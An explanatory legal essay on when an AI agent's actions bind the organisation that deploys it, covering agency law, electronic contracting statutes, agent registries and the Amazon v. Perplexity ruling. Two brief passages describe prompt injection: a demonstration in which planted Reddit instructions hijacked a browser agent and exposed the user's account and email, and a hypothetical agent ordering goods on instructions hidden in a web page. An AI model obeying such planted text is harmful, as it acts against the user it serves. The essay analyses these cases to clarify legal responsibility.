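# Where internal tool use ends and an AI system becomes an economic actor

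## What has to be decided, and the three bodies of rules that bear on it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some of its work, such as sorting files or testing code, stays inside the organisation that runs it. But it can also buy, pay, sell and answer customers, which affects people outside. Contract law and the law of agency may apply to those dealings, and some governments and scholars want to add a duty to register the software. These rules have little to do with a program that only sorts its owner's files, so anyone who uses an AI agent needs to know where internal tool use ends and economic action begins.

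A small bicycle maker might run one AI agent in its office. In one morning, the agent merges duplicate entries in the customer database, pays an outside data service a few cents to look up a delivery address, and orders 500 brake cables from a supplier. Then a customer complains about a bent wheel, and the agent writes back that she will get a $90 refund. The bicycle maker is the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work. It is also the principal, the one on whose behalf the agent acts. The data service, the supplier and the customer are counterparties, the outsiders the agent deals with.

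Which of these actions make the AI agent an economic actor? Merging records looks like internal tool use, while ordering cables looks like trade. The look-up and the refund message are harder to classify. The look-up is a purchase, but so small that most firms would book it as a running cost of the software. The refund message moves no money that morning, but it may lead the customer to drop her complaint to the card company.

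The answer matters because it points to who has to perform the contract and who pays for a mistake. If the order counts as the bicycle maker's own act, the firm must take the cables and pay for them, even if no employee wanted them. A bad merge takes the firm an afternoon to repair, but an order for 5,000 cables instead of 500 leaves two businesses arguing over a bill. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine sales software that sells a product for half its value, and they cite a real company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices that its AI tools had quoted. That executive chose to honour the prices, but a deployer needs to know when it would be legally bound to do so.

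Another question is whether the other side must be told whom it is dealing with. Desai and Riedl explain that when a human buyer acts for a client and hides the client's name or existence, the law makes the buyer personally liable on the contract, because the seller had no way to judge whether the client could pay. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so the supplier cannot hold it liable in the same way. The identity of the firm behind the agent therefore matters more to the supplier than it would with a human buyer.

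### Two senses of "economic actor"

"Economic actor" is not a legal term of art, and people use it for two different things. In the functional sense, it is an AI system whose actions change the rights, duties or assets of someone outside the deployer, while a person or company remains the party bound. In the legal sense, it is an entity run by an AI system that holds assets, makes contracts and answers lawsuits in its own name. Ordering cables can make the bicycle maker's AI agent an economic actor in the functional sense, but not in the legal sense. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the software cannot be liable or enter an agreement itself because it is not a legal entity. Somebody would have to create the entity, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a form of fictional legal personhood through which AI agents would transact.

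The two senses are easy to confuse. In June 2026 Estonia announced plans for official digital identities for AI agents, and Bloomberg reported in a headline that the country was granting "AI bots legal rights". Writing in a personal capacity in *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) objected that the plan gives agents no new rights or legal personhood, at least for now. It extends the system Estonians already use to delegate authority to one another so that it also covers software. The agents would be economic actors only in the functional sense.

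Some writers use "actor" even more loosely. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as "not mere tools, but actors", in contrast to models that produce text or images on request, because agents plan and carry out tasks more independently. By that measure, the bicycle maker's AI agent is already an actor while it merges records. Independence affects how often the software will surprise its owner, but it does not determine whether anyone outside the firm is affected.

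### Why the action is the thing to classify

The bicycle maker ran one AI agent all morning, on one model and with one set of permissions, and it did both internal and external work, so a single label for the whole system will be wrong about some of that work. Stern and Greenwood label whole systems, calling an AI agent "transactional" if it can make binding commitments, including payments. The label is useful to companies that sell such products and must draft terms of service for them. It is less useful to a deployer deciding which steps need a manager's approval, since an AI agent that can make payments may do other things most of the time.

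Anyone who knew an older program could often predict roughly what kind of action it would take. Desai and Riedl note that many earlier software agents worked inside one business to optimise its operations, and that others dealt with outside firms under protocols agreed beforehand, as in stock trading. AI agents built on large language models have no fixed list of possible actions, so knowing the program is much less useful for predicting what they will do.

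Permissions, insurance and registration all attach to systems, and nobody can register an action before it happens, but the deployer still has to sort the actions first. If the AI agent can do even one thing that commits the bicycle maker to an outsider, the firm may have reason to register or insure the whole system, but that does not mean a manager should approve every merged record.

### Agency law

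Agency law covers three parties: the principal, the legal agent who acts for the principal, and the outsider who deals with the legal agent. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under § 1.01, agency is a fiduciary relationship, so the legal agent must put the principal's interests first. It arises when the principal shows assent to the legal agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees to do so.

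Two kinds of authority let a legal agent bind the principal. Actual authority depends on what the principal communicated to the legal agent, as the legal agent reasonably understood it. Apparent authority depends on what the outsider reasonably believed, as long as that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Apparent authority protects outsiders. Without it, Desai and Riedl argue, principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and outsiders could never rely on a legal agent.

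A computer program fits none of the three roles. A comment to § 1.04 of the Restatement describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither principals nor agents. Agency law treats a program as a tool, like a typewriter, calculator or fax machine. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that both roles require a person who can hold rights and owe duties.

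Treating a program as a tool takes away a defence that an employer might have had. An employer can sometimes escape liability for a worker who goes off on a "frolic" of their own and injures somebody, but DeMott rejects the comparison for software. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences for the user under agency law are the same as with any other faulty equipment. The bicycle maker therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the program was only a tool.

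The rule may not be settled. Kolt reads the words "at present" in the comment as leaving room for a different rule as the technology advances. Kolt also points out that the Restatement cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side, including John Fischer's argument that a computer used like a human agent should get the same legal treatment. Matthew Scherer has since added that agency law already deals with agents who have discretion and sometimes disobey instructions. Anthony Bellia, whom Kolt lists among the opponents of treating computers as agents, thought the resulting relationship would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent.

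Simon Chesterman's objection, which Kolt also quotes, matters most in practice. A principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, because the law presumes that the agent then bears some responsibility. If courts treated AI agents as legal agents without making them persons, a supplier who received an unauthorised order might have nobody to hold liable, whereas the instrumentality rule at least attributes every action to a person.

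Agency law still bears on the problem for two reasons. First, it has the most developed answers to when one party's conduct changes another's legal position. Kolt borrows from it by analogy, as do Desai and Riedl, though all three decline to apply it directly. Second, it may apply directly to the company that supplies the software. Stern and Greenwood warn that a firm that operates a shopping agent for its customers could be their legal agent and owe them fiduciary duties.

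### Electronic contracting statutes

Legislators wrote the electronic contracting statutes of the 1990s because many laws required a written document or a signature, and nobody could be sure that an electronic record would satisfy them. The leading American model is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states to enact. Its prefatory note cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep their cancelled cheques. A bank could hardly move to electronic processing while its customers had to store the paper. A U.S. Senate bill that later became the federal E-SIGN Act similarly aimed to remove paper-based obstacles to international transactions by adopting principles from a 1996 United Nations model law.

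The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) gives electronic records the same standing as paper ones and leaves the substance of contract law alone. For automated trading, it adopts an existing term, "electronic agent", which it defines as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one, without review by an individual. The term covers a simple ordering script as well as an AI agent. The prefatory note makes the user of an electronic agent responsible for what it does, whether or not a human reviewed the particular deal.

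UETA also applies action by action. In one of the drafters' examples, a car maker's computer sends an order to a supplier. If the supplier's computer accepts the order, the deal is automated on both sides. If an employee reads and accepts it, only the car maker's side is automated, even though the supplier's equipment may be the same. A "transaction" under the statute must involve at least two persons, so the statute doesn't cover the bicycle maker's database work.

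These statutes are of limited use because they are old. Their drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions. But they foresaw that AI might one day produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left it to the courts to read the definition accordingly.

### Agent registries

An agent registry is a record, public or held by a third party, that ties an AI agent's identifier to a responsible person. The case for having one starts from a gap in existing protocols. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), they can show that an AI agent exists and that somebody gave it technical access, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or under what legal authority it acted. The paper proposes registering each AI system against one or more identified legal persons and attaching terms that software checks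 as the system acts.

Registries are mostly proposals so far, so most deployers today can only plan for registration. Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026, as Teige (2026) reported in *Estonia's Code for AI*. The bill would let people register a code for software that acts on their behalf, and the authorities could look up whose software it is. At first only individuals could register, with one AI agent each, according to the Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The bicycle maker could not register because it is a company. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, as CBS News reported in *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges that the registry A-corps would need depends on infrastructure that does not yet exist.

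### Four criteria and two standards

The functional sense of "economic actor" describes what a deployer is looking for, but it is hard to apply before the event. Whether an action has changed somebody's rights is often what the parties end up disputing. A deployer needs signs that it can check in advance, and four suggest themselves:

- The action crosses an organisational boundary: it reaches a person or organisation other than the deployer.
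- It makes a binding commitment, leaving the deployer with a legal duty that it did not have before.
- A counterparty relies on it, reasonably changing their own conduct because of it.
- It is irreversible, in that nobody can restore the earlier position at a tolerable cost.

The first three are clearly based on the rules above. Irreversibility comes less from those rules than from the ordinary wish to have a person check anything that can't be undone.

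Two standards from the drafting of regulations help in judging each criterion for which actions should count. A legal definition should not be under-inclusive, missing cases that it ought to cover, or over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) bases the first standard on the need for a rule to work and the second on the principle of proportionality.

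A criterion outside the four shows how the two standards work. Suppose the bicycle maker decided that an action counts whenever money moves. This test would include the address look-up, as well as a transfer between two of the firm's own bank accounts, which concerns nobody else. It would miss the refund message, and also the cable order if the supplier sends its invoice at the end of the month. The test fails both standards, though a finance department might well adopt it.

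If the criterion is too narrow, the firm doesn't learn about some of the contracts its system has made until the invoices arrive. If it is too wide, every trivial look-up goes to a manager, who will soon approve them all without reading them. A criterion that fails one standard can still be useful. If it catches every action that should count but also many that should not, it can serve as a first filter, followed by a stricter test. If it catches only actions that should count but misses some, a positive result is conclusive, but after a negative one the deployer has to keep looking.

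## Finding where an action leaves the organisation

An organisation has several boundaries, and they don't coincide. Software logs of what was sent and where are therefore not enough to check whether an action crossed an organisational boundary, even though this looks like the easiest of the four criteria to check. The bicycle maker's customer database may sit on a server rented from a cloud company. When the AI agent merges two records there, data leaves the office and comes back, but the firm has made no deal with anyone. If the firm's wheel workshop is a separate company with the same owner, an order for wheels may never leave the office network, yet one company now owes the other money.

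The network boundary is the edge of the computers that the organisation controls. The boundary of the firm, in economics, is where managers stop giving instructions and start buying. The boundary of the legal person separates one holder of rights and duties from another. Because logs of network traffic show only the network boundary, people may use it in place of the other two.

### Instruction inside the firm, exchange outside it

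In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. A worker usually moves to another department because a manager said to, not because wages there have risen. Coase's answer was that using a market has a cost, because somebody has to find out the prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Within a firm, one employment contract replaces many small ones, and the employer fills in the details later by giving orders. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

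On this account, an AI agent that assigns a bent wheel to the bicycle maker's own mechanic acts inside the firm, and one that books a workshop across town acts outside it. If the assignment is a mistake, a manager can give the mechanic a new instruction, but cancelling the booking may need the workshop's consent.

Coase conceded that there is no hard and fast line, because a contract can give one side more or less power to direct the other. The line can also move. If AI agents make it cheap to compare prices and agree terms, the bicycle maker may start buying work it used to do itself, and more of its software's actions will go to outsiders. But AI agents might also make a large firm cheaper to run. Coase noted that most inventions change both costs, so their effect on the size of firms depends on which cost changes more.

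Prices are a poor guide to where the firm ends, because AI agents can trade with each other inside it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify markets of AI agents by whether they were designed or emerged unplanned, and by how permeable they are to the human economy. A crash among the AI agents could spread from a permeable market to people's jobs and savings, but would stay inside an impermeable one. Tomasev and colleagues expect present trends to produce an unplanned and highly permeable economy.

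Suppose the bicycle maker runs three AI agents and gives each 1,000 credits a week to bid for computing time. If the credits buy nothing else, the auction only shares out the firm's own resources, even though it has bids, prices and winners. Once the agents can also spend credits on data from an outside seller, those purchases leave the firm with a bill. The market as a whole is then permeable, but most of its bids may still be internal, so the deployer has to find the particular step at which credits turn into money or a claim by an outsider.

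### The statutory version, applied to four actions

UETA, the model law on electronic contracting, uses the legal person as the boundary. Under § 2, a transaction is one or more actions that involve at least two persons and form part of their business, commercial or government dealings. "Person" includes individuals, companies, partnerships, government agencies and any other legal or commercial entity. The drafters' comments exclude acts that involve nobody else, such as signing a will alone. The definition does not depend on whose server carries the message or whether the same manager runs both sides.

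| Action by the AI agent | Leaves the firm's own computers? | Leaves common management? | Reaches another legal person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web for suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paying for an address look-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordering wheels from a sister company | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| Messaging another of the firm's AI agents | Perhaps | No | No |

The free search and the paid look-up have the same entry in every column. A search query goes to another company for a business purpose, so a literal reading of § 2 may well cover it, and the search company's terms of service may be a contract. This breadth is workable in UETA because the act imposes little on anyone. It applies only where the parties have agreed to deal electronically, and it mainly puts their electronic records on a par with paper. The same breadth is far more burdensome for a deployer who sends every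 "transaction" to a manager for approval.

Suppose the address look-up service charges 2 cents a call and the AI agent makes 40 calls a day, or 80 cents' worth. If the owner of the bicycle maker opened the account, the owner also accepted the price and the terms. Each call then only adds to a bill under an existing contract, which in Coase's terms is one long contract that has replaced thousands of short ones.

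The AI agent might instead find a cheaper service by itself and pay from a prepaid wallet. Payment protocols such as x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, make this possible. The server responds to a request with a price, and the program pays and repeats the request, without needing an account. Each call may then be a separate deal with an unfamiliar supplier, though it still costs 2 cents. A faulty loop that repeats the call 100,000 times would cost $2,000. Checking the choice of a new supplier and capping the total spend makes more sense than classifying each call.

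The order to the sister company is the reverse case. If the AI agent orders 200 wheels at $60 each and one manager runs both companies, Coase would see little more than an instruction, but under UETA the companies are two persons. The difference hardly matters while both companies are doing well. If the workshop goes bankrupt, its creditors will want the $12,000, and somebody will have to establish whether there was an order and who placed it.

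Two AI agents of the same company may run on models from different providers, so a message between them crosses the internet twice. The message is still internal, since a company cannot owe itself anything. But if the message reserves 500 cables in the warehouse, the second agent may reorder from the cable supplier as soon as stock runs low. That purchase crosses the company's boundary, even though an internal message caused it.

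### Amazon v. Perplexity

In these examples, it is at least clear whose software is acting. When a shopper uses an AI agent that another company built and partly runs, it is also unclear who has crossed the boundary. A U.S. federal appeals court faced that question in August 2026, in a case about hacking law.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can carry out tasks such as shopping when the user tells it to. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon insisted that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its AI agents openly. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian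 counterpart.

District judge Maxine Chesney thought the question was close but granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. The order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeal decision about a company that logged in to Facebook with its users' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this decision lets a platform revoke an outside company's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords. Shoppers' permission was therefore not enough once Amazon had objected. The ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

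On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, one of them a district judge sitting by designation, vacated the injunction. To win under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The panel got no further than the word "accessed". It looked at how the software works:

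1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers return instructions for navigating the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which makes any further request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The panel took this account largely from a brief by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others. EFF reports that the court found the brief's explanation of the system the clearest.

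The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the panel read "whoever" as meaning a person. The Assistant did not qualify, however advanced it was, because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers either, because access means entering a system, and receiving screenshots and returning instructions is not entry. The panel therefore treated the user as the one who entered the computers, with the Assistant's help.

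The panel said Power Ventures was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. A closer precedent was a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than the extension, but neither company's servers communicated with the platform's servers.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says the panel was also concerned that, under Amazon's theory, shoppers could face criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access. Because the same statute creates both crimes and civil claims, the court resolved doubts about its wording against liability. California's law defines access more broadly, but it is also aimed at a person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so that claim failed with the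 federal one. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the panel found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. That evidence included the risk that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product.

The ruling agrees with the Restatement of Agency on this point, but calling the Assistant a tool does not show whose tool it is. It followed the shopper's instructions on what to buy and instructions from Perplexity's servers on where to click. The panel chose between the shopper and Perplexity by looking at which computer connected to Amazon, so it used the network boundary to separate two legal persons.

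#### How far the ruling goes

The panel wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It judged only whether Amazon was likely to win under two statutes, on an early record. It left open whether a company that controls its AI agent more closely, or whose servers contact the website directly, might itself be the one gaining access. Another law firm, ZwillGen, notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss. The publishers' association News/Media Alliance (2026) had argued in a brief that a bot that gains access by misidentifying itself has no authorisation, and that argument remains open.

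The panel also said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access by contract, through its terms of service. If the bicycle maker buys cables on Amazon through Comet, the ruling treats the bicycle maker as the one entering the site, so the firm is answerable for any breach of Amazon's terms. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that those terms let Amazon close the accounts of users who direct AI agents in breach of them, though nothing in the record suggested that it had closed the account of any Assistant user.

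#### Objections

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that website owners were losing the ability to set the terms on which AI agents enter secure systems. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), a software industry association supported the request, arguing that the panel had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and left it deeply uncertain when an operator is responsible for its AI agent. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

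People with no stake in the case also support the association's point about uncertainty. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments in the same post as McCarthy that a provider that does enough for its users eventually becomes the legally relevant actor, but that the line is undefined and "currently invisible". He expects inconsistent judgments and high defence costs.

Wu objects that this architecture will not last. Many AI agents already work from virtual computers on the provider's servers instead of the user's laptop. If Perplexity moved the Assistant there, the shopper's instruction and Amazon's delivery would stay the same, but Perplexity might now be the one gaining access. Wu would look instead at whom the AI agent is acting for. He would presume that a provider shares its user's right of access unless the platform showed that a particular access served the provider's own ends,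 such as a commercial project the user never asked for.

This is a better test for anyone interested in the purchase itself, because it traces the instruction back to the principal. But it is hard for Amazon to apply, because Amazon never sees what the shopper asked for. Wu responds that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest from Perplexity in litigation.

The test also fails to address cases where an AI agent serves neither the user nor the provider. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser company. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained planted instructions, and the attacker ended up with the user's Perplexity account and email. An AI agent hijacked in this way is no longer doing what the user asked, but Wu's exception covers only a provider pursuing its own ends, so the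 presumption of authorisation would apparently still apply.

### Laws that draw the boundary elsewhere

An action can stay inside the firm and still be regulated. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts on the market or "puts into service", which under Article 3 includes supplying a system for its own use. If the bicycle maker built software to rank job applicants or allocate shifts, it would be a provider under the Act even if it never sold a copy. Both uses are on the Act's list of high-risk systems, while merging customer records is not, so the company would have substantial duties for the hiring or shift software once the high-risk rules apply.

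The shift example shows the reason for covering own use. An employee is inside Coase's firm, where the employer gives the orders, but is also a separate legal person with rights to pay and fair treatment. An AI agent that cuts an employee's hours changes another person's position without any message leaving the organisation. A deployer who takes "internal" to mean "inside the firm" would miss this.

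Tax law can move the line in the other direction and treat a go-between as a party to a sale. Article 9a of the EU's implementing regulation on value added tax (VAT) presumes that a marketplace selling apps or other electronic services supplies them itself. A marketplace that sets the general terms, authorises the charge to the customer or authorises delivery cannot rebut this presumption by naming somebody else as the supplier. Article 5b applies a similar test to certain sales of goods, mainly low-value imports and sales by traders from outside the EU. An online platform is the deemed supplier of those goods if it sets any of the terms or takes part in authorising the charge, ordering or delivery.

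A company whose AI agent takes orders through its own checkout might therefore owe VAT as if it had bought the goods and resold them, even if the contract names only the shopper and the merchant. Its VAT liability would not depend on which computer contacted the merchant's server, the fact that decided Amazon's case.

VAT law can also disregard the boundary between legal persons, since EU countries may let closely linked companies register as a group and count as one taxable person. If the bicycle maker and its wheel workshop did so, the $12,000 order would still be a sale between two companies under contract law, but it would not count as a sale for VAT.

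### What the criterion catches wrongly and what it misses

The legal person is the best of the three boundaries for deciding whether an AI agent has acted economically. The network boundary depends on where the software runs, and the firm's boundary does not account for employees and sister companies. Tax and product rules need a separate check.

Even with that choice, the criterion covers far too many actions. It includes web searches, reading a supplier's catalogue and sending an error report to a software vendor. These all reach another company but usually don't change either side's rights, apart from whatever the terms of use add.

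It also misses cases if the deployer looks only at what the AI agent sends. Suppose the AI agent marks an invoice as approved in the bicycle maker's ledger, and a separate payment program pays all approved invoices at midnight. The supplier receives money although the AI agent edited only an internal field. Changing a price in the product table also affects outsiders if the web shop displays whatever the table contains. An AI agent can affect an outsider by doing nothing, too. If its job is to cancel unused subscriptions and it lets a renewal date pass, the firm may owe another year's fee.

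These omissions are easier to fix than the over-inclusion. The deployer can count an action or a deliberate inaction as crossing the boundary if it reaches another legal person, either directly or through later steps that no human will check. To apply this criterion, the deployer needs both a log of outgoing messages and a list of the internal records that trigger payments, orders, published prices or changes to somebody's pay. The criterion then works as a first filter. The merged records stay inside the boundary unless another program acts on them, while the address look-up, the cable order and the refund message go on to a stricter test.

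## Deciding whether an action binds the organisation

The address look-up, the cable order and the refund message all reach another legal person. Each commits the bicycle maker if a contract exists and the bicycle maker is a party to it. Software makes both conditions harder to check. If no human at the firm saw the order, it may seem that nobody agreed to anything, and if the AI agent misread its instructions, the firm may want to disown the result. The statutes make it fairly clear that a program can make a contract, but they rely more on older law to settle whose contract it is.

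### How a program can make a contract

A contract usually forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. Courts mostly judge both steps by what a reasonable person on the other side would have understood, so a buyer who privately meant something else is normally still bound. This test suits software because it doesn't require a court to find an intention inside the machine. But a lawyer could still argue that an offer has to come from somebody who knew about it, and legislators wanted to rule out that argument.

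In the United States, § 14 of UETA does most of this work. Massachusetts enacted it almost word for word, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*. It has three rules:

- Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms.
- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract. It is enough that the individual does something they were free to refuse and had reason to know would make the program complete the deal.
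- The ordinary law of contract determines the terms.

A contract can arise from an exchange between two programs, as when the supplier's computer automatically accepts the cable order, or between a program and a person, as when a customer clicks "buy" in the bicycle maker's web shop.

The wording about unreviewed terms matters more for an AI agent than for an ordering script, which sends the same form every time. An AI agent looking for a cheaper address service may tick a box to accept a website's conditions, which might include automatic renewal or a promise to take disputes to private arbitration. The bicycle maker cannot escape these conditions merely because nobody there read them, though ordinary contract law still determines whether ticking the box was enough to agree.

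The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) has a similar rule at 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h). A contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents were involved in making it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person to be bound. The section has no test for when a program's action is attributable to somebody, so a court has to look for one in other law, usually the state's version of UETA.

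Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), two electronic agents form a contract if their operations indicate acceptance in the circumstances, but a court may grant relief if the operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". The rule is part of the state's Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which concerns dealings in software and online information, so it might cover the bicycle maker's address look-ups but not its brake cables. Under UETA, a party that wants to get out of a deal because of an error has to rely on § 10 or the general law of mistake.

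The newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 for national legislatures to enact. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that the law covers both programs that always give the same output for the same input and AI systems whose output nobody can predict in a particular case. Article 5 prevents anyone from denying a contract's validity solely because no human reviewed the steps that led to it.

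Article 2 extends the law beyond making contracts to carrying them out, changing them and ending them. The guide's examples include an automated rejection of an insurance claim and an automated choice of the amount to deliver under a sales contract. These examples show a weakness in defining a binding commitment as a new legal duty for the deployer. An AI agent that cancels the bicycle maker's fire insurance, or waives a penalty that a supplier owes for late delivery, gives up one of the firm's rights without adding a duty. The firm may lose more this way than from an unwanted order, so a deployer should count giving up a right as a commitment too.

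It is unclear whether any country has enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) status overview of 1 September lists enactments of its other model laws since 1985 but has no column for this one. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth has drafted a model law on digital trade to help its member states adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including this one. A firm should not assume that the articles apply to its contracts unless it can identify a national statute that adopts them.

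### What remains for ordinary contract law

These rules all remove only the objection that no human took part. A deal can still fail for any reason that would defeat a deal between two people, so the deployer has to look at what the AI agent's message does.

Asking a supplier for its price commits nobody. An order is usually an offer, which binds the bicycle maker only once the supplier accepts. A supplier's computer may accept within a second, before anyone can withdraw the order, so a deployer should treat sending an offer as a commitment.

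Under a 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications, a proposal open to all users of a website is only an invitation to make offers, unless it clearly shows an intention to be bound. UNCITRAL (2026) would keep this rule in a single text consolidating its work on electronic commerce. An AI agent that mistakenly lists a $900 bicycle at $90 in a web shop has therefore not sold anything yet. But if the shop's software accepts orders automatically, the firm may have 30 contracts at that price within hours.

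The refund message is the hardest to classify. Under American contract law, a promise generally needs something in return before a court will enforce it. There are at least three possibilities:

- The wheel was under warranty and the firm already owed the customer $90. The message then acknowledges an existing debt.
- The AI agent offered $90 if the customer withdrew her complaint, and she agreed. That is a new contract.
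- The AI agent promised $90 out of goodwill. There may be no contract, although the customer may have a claim if she relied on the promise.

The same $90 could therefore be an old debt, a new one or perhaps none at all, so a deployer can't sort refund messages by amount alone. It needs to know what the firm already owed and whether the message included a request.

### Whose act the order was

Under § 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. This can be proved in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure, such as a password or a digital key, worked properly. Under the drafters' comments, a person's acts include those of an electronic agent the person uses, because the program is that person's tool. In one of their examples, a business's computer issues a purchase order when stock falls to a set level, and the order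 is the act of the business, just as if an authorised employee had typed it.

Under the section, the record's effect depends on the circumstances in which it was created, any agreement between the parties, and other law. UETA therefore attributes the order to the bicycle maker without determining whether the firm has a defence.

Article 7 of the Model Law is more explicit about AI. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", who cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL describes the article as identifying the person "behind" the output, so that nobody can attribute it to the system itself. Other rules determine what that person then has to pay or do.

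The word "uses" is deliberately broad because many firms now work with systems that somebody else runs. According to the guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. It may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the action, what kind of contract it was and how the parties usually dealt with each other. If a software company hosts the purchasing assistant but the bicycle maker sets the budget and receives the cables, the order is attributed to the bicycle maker. The location of the servers hardly matters here, unlike in the Amazon case, where the appeals court asked whose computer contacted Amazon's server.

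It is harder to decide whose action it is when an AI agent has been hijacked. Suppose the bicycle maker's AI agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and orders goods that nobody at the firm wanted. On a literal reading, the attacker might be the person who used the system "for that purpose". But the guide lists interference by third parties among the cases for Article 8, an optional provision on when the other side may rely on an unexpected action. Article 8 applies only once the action has been attributed to a party to the contract, so the guide seems to assume that a hijacked agent's order will often still be attributed to the bicycle maker.

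Attributing an action to the AI system's user may also not settle which organisation is bound. If the bicycle maker hires a purchasing company, and that company uses an AI agent to buy the cables, Article 7 attributes the order to the purchasing company. Agency law then determines whether the purchasing company had the power to bind the bicycle maker. The guide confirms that the article does not displace agency law.

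The attribution rule may eventually apply beyond contracts. In its proposal for a consolidated text, UNCITRAL suggests that it could be the default for any electronic message that an automated system generates in commerce or trade-related services. This might include a customs declaration, which can make a firm liable for duty even without a contract. UNCITRAL announced after its annual session in July 2026 that it would do further work on both the consolidated text and automated contracting.

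### An order for 10,000 brake pads

Suppose the owner of the bicycle maker writes to the AI agent, "Ten more boxes of brake pads, please." The firm has always bought boxes of 100, so the owner wants 1,000 pads. But the supplier recently started selling boxes of 1,000 as well, and the AI agent orders ten of those. At $2 a pad, the bill is $20,000 instead of $2,000. The supplier's computer accepts the order immediately, and no person at either company sees it that day.

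Under § 14 of UETA, the two programs have formed a contract. The order clearly names ten boxes of 1,000, so the owner's different intention does not change its meaning. Under § 9, the order is the bicycle maker's act. Article 7 of the Model Law also attributes the order to the bicycle maker, even though it surprised the owner. To get out of the contract, the bicycle maker would have to turn to the rules on mistake, or to Article 8 if its country has enacted that provision.

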